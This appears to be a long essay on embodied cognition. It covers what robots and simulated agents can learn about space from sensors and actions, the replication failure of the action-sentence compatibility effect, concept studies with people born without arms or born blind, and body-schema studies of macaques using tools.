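Here *x* is the current state and *u* is the action. The robot's body counts as part of the outside world. New wheels would change *f*, because the same command would move the robot differently, and a new camera would change *h*.

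Suppose a robot is in a ring of six identical rooms, which an observer numbers from 0 to 5. It can step clockwise or anticlockwise, and its sensor reports only that the room has two doors. Now suppose the robot is instead in an endless corridor of such rooms, one for each integer. Each step raises or lowers the room number by 1, and the sensor reading is still always the same.

*Equivalent Environments and Covering Spaces for Robots* (Weinstein and LaValle, 2024) calls two environments indistinguishable if every possible sequence of actions produces the same readings in both. The ring and the corridor meet this definition, so the robot could not tell them apart even with a better strategy or a longer memory.

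A better sensor would not rule out the corridor either. If the six rooms were six different colours and the robot could see them, the colours would repeat every six steps, as they would in an endless corridor that repeated the same sequence or a ring of twelve rooms that went through it twice. Weinstein and LaValle prove that for continuous movement on a circle, some endless line would give the robot the same readings, whatever sensor it has. But no ring gives the same readings as an endless corridor with just one red room, because walking far enough round a ring would always bring the robot back to the red room.

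The proof relies on covering maps. A covering map wraps one space onto another so that the small region around each point matches the region around the point it lands on. In the example, the map divides each corridor room's number by six and sends the room to the one numbered with the remainder, so rooms 0, 6 and 12 all land on room 0. A spiral ramp in a car park covers a circular road in the same way. A robot that senses only its immediate surroundings can't tell the ramp from the road if the slope is too gentle to notice. An altimeter would help, but a gyroscope wouldn't, because the robot turns through 360 degrees on each circuit of either. Virtual reality designers exploit this kind of ambiguity when they steer people in headsets in circles while the people believe they are walking straight.

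Some environments are indistinguishable to an agent even though neither covers the other. Suppose a robot either drives round a circular road or climbs about on the wall of a round tower, and its sensor responds only to the robot's direction from the centre. The robot cannot tell the two environments apart, because the wall's extra dimension, height, does not affect the readings.

Weinstein and LaValle therefore give a more general test, which is whether a bisimulation exists between the two environments. A bisimulation is a list of pairs, each with one state from either environment. The two starting states must form a pair, paired states must give the same reading, and taking the same action from both states in a pair must lead to a pair on the list. If such a list exists, the robot gets the same readings in both environments whatever it does, so they are indistinguishable. Conversely, if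 the environments are indistinguishable, pairing the states that each sequence of actions leads to gives a bisimulation.

### Dropping a pebble

The robot could learn more if it had a pebble that it could drop and recognise. Suppose it leaves the pebble in one room and walks clockwise. If it first finds the pebble again after six steps, it is in a ring of six rooms. If it has walked *n* steps without finding the pebble, it has ruled out rings of up to *n* rooms. However far it walks, it can never establish that it is in an endless corridor, because a larger ring would have given the same readings so far.

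The new action lets the agent learn a fact that a sharper view of the identical rooms would not have revealed. Weinstein and LaValle describe a practical use for this trick. An earlier team designed a robot that detects only the directions in which the distance to the nearest wall changes suddenly, as it does at a corner. The robot can build a map from these directions and find its way efficiently around a space with no obstacles in the middle. But if it circles a pillar, it may keep adding the same regions to its map as though they were new. The designers solved this by having the robot leave pebbles.

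Weinstein and LaValle leave open whether their theory can accommodate pebbles elegantly. One way is to count the pebble's position as part of the state. Even then, the ring would give the same readings as a corridor in which dropping a pebble makes identical pebbles appear in every sixth room and picking it up removes them all. The robot's conclusion depends on assuming that pebbles don't behave this way. An inferential theorist would call that assumption prior knowledge, whereas Gibson would treat it as a fact about the places where robots live.

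### Which places count as different

Steven LaValle, a roboticist at the University of Oulu in Finland, and his colleagues use similar mathematics in an enactivist theory of robots. *An enactivist-inspired mathematical model of cognition* (Weinstein, Sakcak and LaValle, 2022) begins with five principles from enactivist writings, including that perceiving is a skilled activity and that the brain doesn't use states with content. The model is meant to describe basic cognition mathematically in a way that even Hutto and Myin could accept. It treats the brain, the body and the environment alike, as states connected by transitions, and labels each transition with a sensation and a movement. Joining two such systems produces a third of the same kind.

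Weinstein, Sakcak and LaValle's main concept is sufficiency. A way of sorting states into classes is sufficient if the present class and the next action always determine the next class. Suppose room 0 of the ring has a lamp, and the robot can only tell light from dark and step clockwise. Sorting the rooms into lit and dark is not sufficient, because a step from room 5 leads to the light but a step from room 2 leads to another dark room. The sorting becomes sufficient if it also separates the dark rooms by how many steps away the lamp is. This gives six classes, one for each room, and no coarser sorting that keeps lit and dark rooms separate is sufficient. They prove that the coarsest sufficient sorting that keeps the original classes separate is always unique.

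Now suppose the ring, lamp and light sensor stay the same, but the robot has longer legs and always moves two rooms at a time. If it starts in room 0, it goes to room 2, then room 4, then back to the lamp in room 0. If it starts in an odd-numbered room, it never reaches the lamp, so it can't tell rooms 1, 3 and 5 apart. Those three rooms now form a single class, which leaves only four classes.

Weinstein, Sakcak and LaValle conclude that the world exists objectively but is also "brought about" by the agent. The example supports this conclusion if "brought about" means that an agent's body helps determine which differences the agent can detect and use. But an observer can see that there are six rooms whatever the robot's stride, so the example doesn't support the stronger claim that nothing has a nature wholly of its own. The theory also doesn't settle the dispute about content, because an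 engineer could describe the short-legged robot's six classes as representing its distance from the lamp without changing the mathematics.

In *An Internal Model Principle For Robots*, Weinstein, Alshammari and colleagues (2024) call a robot surpriseless if it gets the same reading whenever it is in the same internal state, which the robot could check from the inside. They prove that if actions can take the robot and its environment from any combined state to any other, the robot is surpriseless exactly when there is a bisimulation between its internal states and those of the environment. Under this condition, a robot that learns to predict its readings perfectly develops a structure that matches its environment, much as Richens and colleagues' competent agents do.

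But the match extends only to differences that affect the readings. In the ring of identical rooms, a robot with just one internal state would predict every reading correctly, even though nothing in it would correspond to the number of rooms.

### Discovering space

These robots start with a list of possible actions, and the mathematics describes where each one leads. A harder problem is how an agent with no notion of space could discover that it exists in space. The mathematician Henri Poincaré suggested that it could look for changes it can undo by moving, which he thought were changes of position. If a ball moves a metre away from someone, they can restore the original view by walking a metre towards it, but no movement will restore the view if the ball turns from red to blue.

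Terekhov and O'Regan (2019), in *Learning abstract perceptual notions*, tested this idea with a simulated agent on a line. Its body is a tray in which a muscle slides two light sensors from side to side. The muscle produces a signal that depends on the sensors' position, but the signal's scale is stretched in some places and squashed in others, and the agent doesn't know how. Five lamps are placed at random nearby.

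The agent slides its sensors across the tray and records the muscle signal and the light readings at each step. The program then shifts the whole agent sideways without warning, and the agent scans again. Where the two scans overlap, the light readings are the same but the muscle signals are different. The agent pairs the muscle signals that had matching light readings.

For example, suppose the tray runs from 0 to 1 and the muscle signal is the square of the sensors' true position. After a shift of 0.2 to the right, the sensors at 0.3 face the place they had faced from 0.5, and at 0.7 they face the place they had faced from 0.9. The agent pairs a signal of 0.25 with one of 0.09, and 0.81 with 0.49. The signals differ by 0.16 in the first pair and 0.32 in the second, but the same shift produced both pairs, so the agent can correctly treat the two distances as equal.

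The complete list of pairs for one shift is a function, φ. It depends on the size and direction of the shift, but not on where the lamps are or where the agent started. After learning the functions for 191 shifts, the agent measures the distance between two muscle signals, *p*₁ and *p*₂, by the shift that links them:

distance(p₁, p₂) = the largest value of |p − φ(p)|, where φ(p₁) = p₂

In the example, this gives a distance of 0.36 for every pair that the 0.2 shift links. Doubling the shift to 0.4 gives 0.64, which is less than twice 0.36, so the formula identifies equal distances but doesn't guarantee the right proportions. In the simulation, however, a scale based on these distances closely matched the sensors' true positions.

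The simulation shows that an agent's readings can contain enough information to recover a scale of distance. It doesn't show that a brain would recover one, because Terekhov and O'Regan designed the procedure for this purpose. The agent also doesn't need to choose its movements. The procedure uses the signal from the muscle, not the command to it, so it would work just as well if someone else slid the sensors.

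### Space without rotation, and space made of sound

In *Space as an Invention of Active Agents*, Terekhov and O'Regan (2016) describe a two-dimensional agent that slides a small retina around inside its body. After learning a shift from a circle of lights, the agent could recognise the same shift in a square, a triangle or a star. It could also distinguish a change in its own position from a change in the shape of what it saw.

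This retina could not rotate, so the agent would treat position, but not orientation, as spatial. It would treat an arrow turning from left to right as the same kind of change as a ball changing colour. By contrast, Laflaquière, O'Regan and colleagues (2018) recovered a structure that combines a plane, corresponding to a retina's position, with a circle, corresponding to its orientation.

The surroundings also have to be varied enough. *Unsupervised Emergence of Egocentric Spatial Structure from Sensorimotor Prediction* (2019) presents a similar model, which assumes that every position of the sensor gives a different reading. This assumption fails in the ring of identical rooms, but the model also works with a weaker one, that any two positions give different readings in at least some of the environments the agent encounters.

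Terekhov and O'Regan also imagine an agent that can't move through space. It hears continuous notes through a single hair cell, and it can change which pitch the cell responds to most strongly. When a chord shifts up or down, the agent can restore the original response by retuning the cell. The same procedure would therefore lead it to treat pitch as a space in which chords move.

They call this agent's notion of space false and suggest that human space might also be a mere construct. But the agent would be right that chords can keep their structure while moving along a scale, and would be wrong only if it also believed the scale was a physical place. The example shows that compensable changes aren't enough to establish that physical space exists, though physical space could still be why people encounter them.

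### Counting dimensions

In *Is there something out there?*, Philipona, O'Regan and Nadal (2003) showed how an agent with unknown sensors and muscles could work out how many independent kinds of compensable change there are. Laflaquière, Argentieri and colleagues (2018), in *A Non-linear Approach to Space Dimension Perception by a Naive Agent*, give the formula as:

d = m + e − b

Each letter is a number of independent ways the sensory input can change. The agent finds *m* when only it moves, *e* when only the environment changes, and *b* when both do. Changes that either the agent or the environment could produce count in both *m* and *e* but only once in *b*, so *m* + *e* − *b* is *d*, the number of ways the agent can undo what the environment does.

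For example, a camera might slide along a rail and open or close its aperture, while a lamp slides along a parallel rail. The camera can shift the image and change its brightness, so *m* is 2. The lamp can only shift the image, so *e* is 1. Together they still produce only shifts and brightness changes, so *b* is 2 and *d* is 2 + 1 − 2 = 1. This is correct because the rail has one dimension.

If the lamp also had a dimmer, *e* and *d* would both rise to 2. The method would count brightness as if it were a second dimension of space, because the camera could compensate for a brighter lamp by closing its aperture. The Neurorobotics Project's *Inferring Space from Sensorimotor Dependencies*, which documents a software version of the method, gives the similar example of someone half-closing their eyes when a light becomes twice as bright.

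In *Perception of the structure of the physical world using unknown multimodal sensors*, Philipona, O'Regan and colleagues applied the approach to a simulated rat's head with eyes, ears and whiskers. They mixed its 90 sensory signals into 300 inputs so that the data didn't identify which sense a signal came from. The environment consisted of nine lights that could each move in three dimensions. The algorithm found 14 ways the body could change the input, 27 ways the environment could, and 35 for the two together. The result was 14 + 27 − 35 = 6, the correct number of rigid movements in ordinary space, where an object can move in three directions and rotate about three axes.

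Different kinds of movement can give the same *d*. Laflaquière and colleagues simulated a head that could turn but not travel. The head and its eyes could move in nine ways and the lights in six, and moving both together gave 12 kinds of change, so *d* was 9 + 6 − 12 = 3. But an agent that slid and turned on a flat surface would also get 3, from two directions and one rotation. To tell these cases apart, the agent would have to learn how movements combine. Two slides have the same result in either order, but turning a book forwards and then sideways leaves it facing a different way from turning it sideways and then forwards. Philipona and colleagues planned to use such differences to separate sliding from rotation.

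The method also needs favourable conditions. The experimenters kept the environment still while the algorithm measured the effects of the body's movements, and an agent on its own would have to find such periods. In Laflaquière and colleagues' tests, the simplest way of counting dimensions worked well for movements of up to a millionth of a degree, but it became less reliable as the movements grew. A method designed for larger movements failed to find either *m* or *b*. The researchers then changed how the agent moved to spread its data more evenly. An agent's choice of movements can therefore affect how good its evidence is, even if someone else's movements could have produced the same evidence.

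### A pile of photographs

All these agents keep track of which sensor readings go with which movements. Caselles-Dupré, Garcia-Ortiz and Filliat (2019) prove in *Symmetry-Based Disentangled Representation Learning requires Interaction with Environments* that a learner given only still images in no particular order can't determine how actions transform its world. Another world with the same possible states but different effects of actions could have produced exactly the same images.

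Their example is an agent that can change colour. In one world, the action turns red into green, green into blue and blue into red. In another, it turns red into blue, blue into green and green into red. Photographs from both worlds show a red agent, a green agent and a blue agent, so no collection of photographs reveals which world they came from. A learner might do better with a dozen hues if it assumed that each action makes only a small change, since it could then order the hues by similarity. But it still wouldn't know which way the action moved through that order.

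Caselles-Dupré and colleagues trained programs on images of a disc that could move left, right, up or down and reappeared at the opposite side when it crossed an edge. A program trained on still images learned to encode the disc's position but did not learn how the actions changed it. Another program learned both from 15,000 records, each containing an image, an action and the next image.

Their theorem requires records of actions and their outcomes, but someone else could have performed the actions. Despite the paper's title, the learner doesn't have to interact with anything. This supports Held's idea that a learner needs to connect movements with their sensory results, but not the idea that the learner must make the movements itself.

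A film without a record of the actions might not be enough. Suppose one button moves the agent forwards through the colours and another moves it backwards, and somebody presses them at random. The film would show red turning into green about as often as into blue, and likewise for the other colours. The viewer would need to know which button caused each change.

### Watching and intervening

Even a complete record of what happened can leave causes uncertain. Suppose a robot looks into a room 100 times and notes whether a lamp and a fan are on:

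| | Fan on | Fan off |
|---|---|---|
| Lamp on | 40 | 10 |
| Lamp off | 10 | 40 |

Suppose an agent repeatedly looks into a room and finds that a fan is on 80% of the time when a lamp is on and 20% of the time when the lamp is off. The lamp might be controlling the fan, with some failures, but the fan might equally be controlling the lamp, or a hidden timer might be controlling both. Each arrangement can produce exactly these numbers, so the agent cannot find out which is correct by looking more times.

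The robot can learn more by switching the lamp on itself, at times it chooses by tossing a coin. If the lamp controls the fan, the fan should still be on about 80% of the time. If the fan controls the lamp, or a timer controls both, the fan should be on about 50% of the time, its overall rate, because the robot has overridden whatever normally controls the lamp. The robot can then distinguish these two cases by switching the fan on at random. The lamp will be on about 80% of the time if the fan controls it, and about 50% if the timer does.

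The computer scientist Judea Pearl writes P(fan on | do(lamp on)) for the probability that the fan is on after an intervention turns the lamp on, and P(fan on | lamp on) for the probability after merely seeing that the lamp is on. Because of the timer, the first is 50% and the second is 80%.

Observation alone can sometimes rule out a causal explanation. If the lamp always came on a second before the fan, the fan could hardly be causing the lamp to come on, although a timer could be switching on both. Patterns among three or more variables can also rule out some causal arrangements. The learner doesn't have to be the one who intervenes, since a record of someone else's coin tosses and what happened after each one would be just as informative.

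A record of someone else's actions can mislead if it omits their reasons. For example, if a caretaker switches on a lamp whenever the room is hot, and the heat also starts a fan, the record would make it seem that the lamp causes the fan to run. An agent that controls the lamp itself can choose at random when to switch it on, and know that it has done so. This is a practical advantage of acting, although an honest report of how the caretaker chose would remove it.

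A robot that moves around a room to get a better view of a lamp can learn how its readings depend on its position, which is a sensorimotor contingency. Moving does not intervene on the lamp, so it cannot reveal what would happen if the lamp changed. To learn that, the robot must have a body that can work the switch or find someone who has already worked it.

### Where the limits come from

Some limits on what an agent can find out come only from its body, and a new sensor or action can remove them. The long-legged robot can't tell rooms 1, 3 and 5 apart, but a robot with a shorter stride could do so in the same ring. An agent whose retina can't rotate could learn to treat orientation as spatial if it became able to turn.

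Other limits come from the environment. If six rooms are alike in every respect, a robot can't determine which one it started in, whatever sensors it has. The environment has to contain a landmark, or the robot has to make one. The robot may need to sense a landmark only once. In an example from *Limits of specifiability for sensor-based robotic planning tasks* (2025), a robot doesn't know which side of a symmetrical environment it is on until it gets its first light or dark reading. It then knows where it is and can keep track of its position by recording its own movements.

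A third kind of limit remains however good the robot's equipment is. No finite walk can show that a corridor is endless. If the robot drops a pebble and comes across it again further on, that rules out an ordinary corridor, but not one that copies pebbles. The alternatives left after each new instrument are stranger, and the robot needs some other reason to reject them. This resembles Hohwy's argument that a brain has no evidence independent of its sensory input. But a robot that finds its pebble after six steps has still learned something true about the ring, provided that it isn't in one of those strange corridors.

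The limits on what a learner can get from still images and passive watching come from the records it has, and not necessarily from its body. Another agent can supply the missing information. For example, a robot without a pebble could learn that it is in a ring from a robot with a pebble, if it could receive and understand the message. In this mathematics a message is just another sensor reading, and Weinstein and LaValle compare environments only for agents with the same sensors and actions. Their theory therefore doesn't address whether two agents with very different bodies could mean the same thing by "ring".

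## Do different bodies produce different concepts?

A man born without arms can know what shovelling is without ever having held a shovel. Whether he means exactly what a gardener means by the word depends on what concepts are made of. The two people can share the concept if it is a symbol whose meaning doesn't depend on how anyone learned it. But if it consists partly of traces of what a person's own body has felt and done, they can't share it fully, even if they agree on every fact about shovels.

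### Up, front and back

Lakoff and Johnson base their case for bodily concepts on metaphor. Someone might explain an election to a child by comparing it to a race, but this works only if the child already understands races. Not every concept can come from a metaphor, and Lakoff and Johnson think people get the first ones from moving a human body around. They count *up* as one, because almost every movement people make changes their upright posture, maintains it or takes it into account. Others are *front*, *back*, *pushing* and *pulling*. People then build more abstract concepts out of these, which is why Johnson writes in *embodied mind embodied meaning embodied thought* (The Philosophers' Magazine) that bodies shape "both what we think and how we think".

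Their spherical creature might have more human concepts than they suggest. If it lived under gravity, it might learn *up* by finding it harder to roll uphill than downhill and by watching things fall. The argument from metaphor also doesn't explain how people know which parts of a comparison to use. A child who knew about races but not elections might expect the first candidate to reach the polling station to win. To see why that is wrong, the child has to learn something about votes that can't be learned from races.

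### Concepts as replayed experience

The psychologist Lawrence Barsalou has a more detailed theory, which he first set out in 1999 under the name "perceptual symbols". In *Grounded Cognition*, Barsalou (2026) proposes that concepts are made largely of stored experience. When someone meets a dog, the brain stores some of the activity involved in seeing it, stroking it and feeling fond or afraid of it. Later the brain can partly replay that activity, which Barsalou calls simulation. Memories of many dogs, perhaps linked by the word "dog", become a concept that the person can use to think about dogs in general. Traditional cognitive scientists think the brain's symbols are instead arbitrary, like the word "dog", which doesn't resemble a dog and could be replaced by any other sound. They call such symbols amodal because they don't belong to any sense.

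According to this theory, thinking about a lake reactivates some of the brain areas that responded to real lakes. These include areas that control swimming, but the activity is too weak to make the person swim. Creatures with different senses and limbs would therefore have different concepts of a lake.

But stored experiences also differ between people with similar bodies. Someone who was once bitten by a terrier and someone who grew up with a labrador have different memories of dogs, yet they can disagree about whether dogs make good pets, which they could hardly do if each meant something different by "dog". So different stored experiences don't automatically change what a concept is about, even when they differ because of the body.

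### Handles, sentences and kicks

Psychologists have looked for signs that people use their motor systems when they think about objects and actions. In 1998, Mike Tucker and Rob Ellis showed people pictures of objects such as pans and asked whether each was upright or upside down. People answered by pressing a button with their left or right index finger. They were faster when the handle pointed to the same side as the finger they had to use, although its direction was irrelevant to the question. The result fits the idea that seeing a pan prepares the hand that would grasp it. But a handle that sticks out to the right may simply draw attention to the right.

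The action-sentence compatibility effect seemed to be more direct evidence about meaning. In 2002, Arthur Glenberg and Michael Kaschak asked people whether sentences made sense. Some sentences described movement towards the body, such as "open the drawer", and others described movement away from it, such as "close the drawer". People answered by moving a hand towards or away from themselves to a button. In the first experiment, with 35 people, responses were faster when the hand moved in the direction the sentence described. The effect was 155 milliseconds, nearly 9% of the average response time of about 1,766 milliseconds.

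Brain recordings suggested the same. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, reading "kick" or "punch" activates the motor areas that control those movements, and magnetic stimulation of these areas can affect how people understand the words.

### Eighteen laboratories

The action-sentence effect has not held up. *A pre-registered, multi-lab non-replication of the action-sentence compatibility effect (ACE)* (Morey, Kaschak and colleagues, 2021) reports a large attempt to repeat it, which Glenberg and Kaschak themselves joined. Eighteen laboratories recruited 1,492 people and analysed results from 1,278 of them, excluding left-handers and people who made many mistakes, among others. Participants held down a button while they listened to a sentence such as "Art handed you the pen" or "You handed Art the pen". If the sentence made sense, they let go and pressed a second button,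 either nearer to them or further away, depending on the colour of a square on the screen. The researchers measured how long people took to lift their finger from the first button.

For native English speakers, the average times in milliseconds were:

| | Response towards the body | Response away from the body |
|---|---|---|
| Sentence about movement towards the body | 1,928 | 1,929 |
| Sentence about movement away from the body | 1,941 | 1,942 |

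The direction of the response made the same one-millisecond difference whichever way the pen moved. The effect was 0.0036 standard deviations for native speakers and −0.019 for fluent non-native speakers, and no laboratory found a reliable effect. The researchers had decided in advance to treat any effect below 2.5% of the response time as negligible. For native speakers, the 95% confidence interval stayed within about half a percent of zero.

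Morey and colleagues used a later version of the task, so the original version might still work. But Megan Papesh had already run nine experiments on the effect, and eight failed to find it, including two that followed the original closely. Morey and colleagues conclude that their result undermines confidence in experiments of this type, but has no clear implications for brain imaging or studies that use very different methods.

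### Does the motor activity come afterwards?

In 2008, the psychologists Bradford Mahon and Alfonso Caramazza offered an explanation of the brain recordings in which movement isn't part of a word's meaning. On their account, someone who reads "kick" first understands the word, and activity then spreads to things the person associates with kicking, including how to move a leg. Similarly, seeing a picture of a dog can call up the sound of the word "dog", but that sound isn't part of the concept of a dog. Recording motor activity during reading isn't enough to distinguish this account from Barsalou's.

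Magnetic stimulation should be more informative, because the experimenter interferes with the motor cortex instead of only observing it. But *Conceptual processing of action verbs with and without motor representations* (Vannuscorps and Caramazza, 2019) points out that such studies have produced contradictory results and that stimulating one area also affects others connected to it.

Pierce Edmiston and Gary Lupyan (2017) interfered with vision instead, which made people worse at answering questions such as "Does a swan have a beak?" but not "Does a swan lay eggs?" This suggests that people use something like a visual image to answer questions about appearance, but can use other knowledge about swans without one.

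Mahon proposes a compromise in which amodal symbols form the core of a concept and simulations add to it. Barsalou replies that there is little compelling evidence for amodal symbols in the brain. He also thinks it would be hard to explain how humans came to have them if other animals don't. This is a reasonable challenge, but even if the amodal theory failed to explain concepts, that wouldn't show that movement is part of them.

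Some philosophers distinguish a concept from a conception. The concept of a bachelor is that of an unmarried man. A person's conception of a bachelor might include being young and going to many parties, but an elderly bachelor who stays at home is still a bachelor. Similarly, the way a person grasps a pan might belong to their conception of pans without being part of what "pan" means.

If anything that varies with a person's body counts by definition as part of a conception rather than a concept, no experiment could show that concepts depend on the body. A fairer test is to check whether people who lack the relevant bodily experience can recognise, classify and reason about the same things as everyone else.

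### People born without hands

Caramazza and Gilles Vannuscorps have carried out several such tests with people born without arms or with severely shortened ones. These people can't silently imitate most hand movements, because they have never been able to make them. *Typical action perception and interpretation without motor simulation* (Vannuscorps and Caramazza, 2016) reports eight experiments in which they understood, predicted and remembered other people's hand and arm actions as efficiently as anyone else. They also shared a bias that researchers had taken as a sign of motor simulation. They saw a moving arm as slightly further along its path than it was, unless the position ahead would have been awkward for a real body.

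The experiment on verbs tested concepts more directly. One participant was a 53-year-old man with no left arm and a short right one, who uses his feet to write, type and eat with a fork. The other was a 47-year-old woman with short arms and no elbows or wrists. They decided as fast as possible whether each of a series of French verbs referred to a concrete or an abstract action. The man had performed 116 of the concrete actions and had never performed another 40. The woman had performed 130 and had never performed another 28. Twenty people with ordinary arms, who had performed all of these actions, did the same task. Their results showed how much harder the verbs for the actions each participant had never performed were for reasons unrelated to experience, such as being rarer.

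The two participants were not unusually slow or inaccurate with verbs for actions they had never performed, as they should have been if motor traces are an important part of what a verb means. The researchers estimated that 64% of people with ordinary arms would show a larger gap between the two sets of verbs than the man did, and 33% a larger gap than the woman did. But with only two participants these estimates are very uncertain, and the second could be anywhere from 4% to 75%. The task is also fairly shallow, since a person can know that shovelling is a concrete action without knowing much about how people do it.

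The man who writes with his feet can recognise someone writing by hand, and nobody would think he was misusing the word "write" if he described it that way. This suggests that his own movements are not part of what he means by the word. If they were, his concept would be of something people do with their toes.

In *Effector-specific motor simulation supplements core action recognition processes in adverse conditions*, Vannuscorps and Caramazza (2023) found a limit to these results and revised part of their 2016 conclusion. They compared eight people born without typical arms with 27 controls. They first showed longer and longer clips of an actress miming actions such as playing the guitar, and both groups typically needed just under a second of video to recognise the action. They then showed an actor's movements using only 12 dots at his joints. The seven participants who had legs typically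 recognised 10 of 20 arm actions and 18 of 20 other actions, compared with 14 and 17 for the controls. Both groups recognised nearly all of the same arm actions in ordinary video. The eighth participant, who had no arms or legs, did worse than the controls on both arm actions and other actions in the dot displays.

Being able to make a movement seems to help people recognise it when the image is poor. Vannuscorps and Caramazza suggest that viewers silently imitate the movement to keep it in mind while they identify it. This is a difference in how well people apply a concept in difficult conditions. Someone who can recognise fishing in an ordinary video but not from a few moving dots still knows what fishing is.

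People also seem to use their own bodies to tell left hands from right hands in pictures. They take longer when the pictured hand is in a position that would be hard for them to adopt, according to *Towards Strong Inference in Research on Embodiment*. Maimon-Mor, Schone and colleagues (2020), in *Motor control drives visual bodily judgements*, found that people born with one hand made more errors on this task than people who had lost a hand or people with two hands. However, people born with one hand have also never seen themselves with two, so the errors could come from a lack of visual experience.

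### Losing a hand

People who lose a hand in adulthood may not be a good test, because motor traces of the hand can outlast it. Reilly and Sirigu (2011) explain in *Motor Cortex Representation of the Upper-Limb in Individuals Born without a Hand* that magnetic stimulation of an amputee's motor cortex can make them feel the missing hand move.

In 2025, Hunter Schone, Tamar Makin and colleagues reported scanning the brains of three adults before and after a planned arm amputation. Before the operation, the patients moved their fingers in the scanner. Afterwards, they tried to move the missing fingers, and the pattern of activity in the brain's hand area was much the same. The area that responds to the lips had not spread into the hand area, although researchers had long thought it would.

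An amputee who still understands "grasp" is therefore consistent with Barsalou's theory, because the brain could still replay what grasping was like. The scans also fit O'Regan and Noë's view that perceivers need knowledge from earlier movement but don't have to be moving now. But the scans don't show that the hand map is part of any concept. People who never had the limb are much more informative on that question than people who lost it.

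### Concepts of things one can't touch

Even if Barsalou is right about pans and dogs, it is hard to say what movement or sensation could be part of *justice* or *democracy*. Lakoff and Johnson would appeal to metaphor, but that has the same difficulty as in the example of the race and the election. Barsalou argues that traditional theories have explained abstract concepts even less well. He cites recent studies, including one by Briony Banks and Louise Connell from 2022, as growing evidence that sensory and motor information is central to abstract concepts. He could well be right. A person thinking about justice may picture a courtroom or feel angry about an unfair decision. But two people can picture quite different scenes and still be arguing about the same thing, so evidence that such images are common doesn't show that they determine the concept.

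The same concept can also be concrete for one person and abstract for another. The 2023 *Consensus Paper* on abstract concepts gives the example of someone born blind who wants to match a shirt to a pair of trousers. For that person, colour is an abstract property they can't see, touch or smell, but it matters to everyone they meet.

### Colour without sight

John Locke was wrong to think that no explanation could make a person born blind understand colour. He suggested that if someone told them marigolds are yellow, they might take "yellow" to mean the texture of the petals. But in the 1980s, Barbara Landau and Lila Gleitman found that a blind four-year-old called Kelli already knew that colour belongs to physical objects and that people can perceive it only with their eyes. Blind adults also know that red is more like orange than like green.

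People born blind know less about the colours of particular things. Kim, Elli and Bedny (2019), in *Knowledge of animal appearance among sighted and blind adults*, asked 20 people born blind and 20 sighted people to sort cards with the names of 30 animals, in Braille or in print, by shape, skin texture and colour. On a scale where 1 is perfect agreement and 0 is none, the two groups' sortings correlated at 0.81 for shape and 0.77 for texture, but only 0.35 for colour. Sighted participants put polar bears with sheep and swans because all are white, but the blind participants' sortings showed no such groups.

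Kim and colleagues conclude that blind people mostly infer what an animal looks like from what kind of animal it is. Blind participants judged, for example, that bats have the texture of a mammal and the shape of a bird. Such inferences don't work well for colour, since closely related animals such as polar bears and grizzly bears can have very different colours. If blind people mainly learned about appearance by remembering descriptions, colour should have been easier than shape or texture, because sighted people described colours more briefly and consistently.

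But people may not often mention things that are easy to describe. Few people say that a swan is white when everyone present can see it. Ostarek, Van Paridon and Montero-Melis (2019) argue in a published response, *Sighted people's language is not helpful for blind individuals' acquisition*, that sighted people's language gives blind people little help in learning the typical colours of animals. Blind people may therefore remember the descriptions they hear but hear too few of them.

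Later studies tested more general knowledge of colour. In 2021, Judy Kim, Marina Bedny and colleagues tested 20 blind and 19 sighted adults. The science writer Emma Barratt reports that both groups made similar inferences about the colours of unfamiliar objects, based only on the objects' category. People in both groups think, for example, that two strawberries are more likely to be the same colour than two cars.

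Hauptman, Keil and colleagues, in *Learning visual appearance from language is mediated by causal intuitive theories*, asked blind and sighted people how many colours various manufactured objects would have. The objects came in 30 pairs with similar shapes, and in each pair having many colours would help one object do its job but not the other, as with a book of fairy tales and an instruction manual. Nineteen blind people's estimates correlated with those of a group of 40 sighted people at 0.59 on average, compared with 0.72 for another 19 sighted people. The estimates of a language model trained only on text correlated with those of both blind and sighted people at about 0.5. Both groups of people gave more colours to objects for which colour was useful, but they often explained their answers differently. One sighted person said that the fairy-tale books they owned were colourful, whereas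 a blind person said that such books are for children and that colours attract a child's attention.

These results count strongly against the idea that people need to have seen colours to think about them. Blind people can also know a colour fact without giving it the same weight that sighted people do. *Haptic Compensation in Blind People's Conceptual Representations* (2025) notes that most of the blind participants in an earlier study could name the colours of fruits and vegetables but did not use colour when sorting them into groups. In the terms of the bachelor example, they share sighted people's concept of a banana but have a different conception of it.

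In a narrower sense of "concept", a person born blind probably does lack the concept of what red looks like. O'Regan and Noë would say this person lacks practical knowledge of how red things affect the eye as one moves. But having eyes may matter more here than moving them, and none of these studies can separate the two effects.

The blind participants also live among people who can see. They can reason that a children's book will be colourful because sighted people have told them that colours exist, that objects differ in colour and that children like bright ones. They could learn that school buses are yellow only because someone said so. Their knowledge may therefore still depend on other people's sight. In a community where nobody had ever been able to see, nobody would talk about yellow. People might notice that some stones get hotter than others in the same sunlight and eventually conclude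 that some surfaces absorb more of something than others. That would be a start on a theory of light, but they still wouldn't know which flowers are yellow.

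## Tools and scientific instruments

A blind person can find a kerb by tapping it with a cane. In *Phenomenology of Perception* (1945), Merleau-Ponty used this example to argue that people who have mastered a tool perceive through it instead of perceiving the tool itself. A beginner feels the handle press against the palm and has to work out what the tip has hit, while an experienced user feels the kerb, because the tip has become what Merleau-Ponty called "an area of sensitivity". William James made the same observation in 1890 about a draughtsman's pencil and a surgeon's knife.

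This describes the experience well, but it doesn't settle what has happened to the cane. The user may just have learned to attend to the kerb instead of the palm. Cane users can still notice the pressure on their palm, just as users of camera-to-touch devices can still notice the tickling on their skin. A stronger claim is that the brain processes the cane as if it were an extension of the arm. Some philosophers go further and count certain tools as parts of the mind.

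### Monkeys with rakes

The best-known evidence that the brain treats a tool as part of the arm comes from *Coding of modified body schema during tool use by macaque postcentral neurones* (1996), by Atsushi Iriki, Michio Tanaka and Yoshiaki Iwamura. They trained two macaques to pull in distant food with a rake and recorded from cells in the parietal cortex. Some cells fired both when something touched the monkey's hand and when the monkey saw something near the hand. The area in which a visible object makes such a cell fire is called its visual receptive field.

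Maravita and Iriki report in *Tools for the body (schema)* that after five minutes of raking, some of these fields had stretched to include the whole rake. The fields did not stretch when the monkey merely held the rake. Iriki and his colleagues concluded that the rake had become part of the monkey's body schema, the unconscious model of the body that guides movement. Hoffmann (2020), in *Body models in humans, animals, and robots*, calls the body schema an umbrella notion for a range of phenomena, not the name of a specific mechanism.

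In a later experiment, Iriki, Tanaka and colleagues hid monkeys' hands under a panel and showed the hands on a screen (*Self-images in the video monitor coded by monkey intraparietal neurons*, 2001). Of 227 cells with a visual field around the real hand, 62 also responded to objects near its image. When a monkey used a rake, the field could extend along the rake's image too. Pak cites tool-based receptive fields as evidence that perception and action can't be neatly separated.

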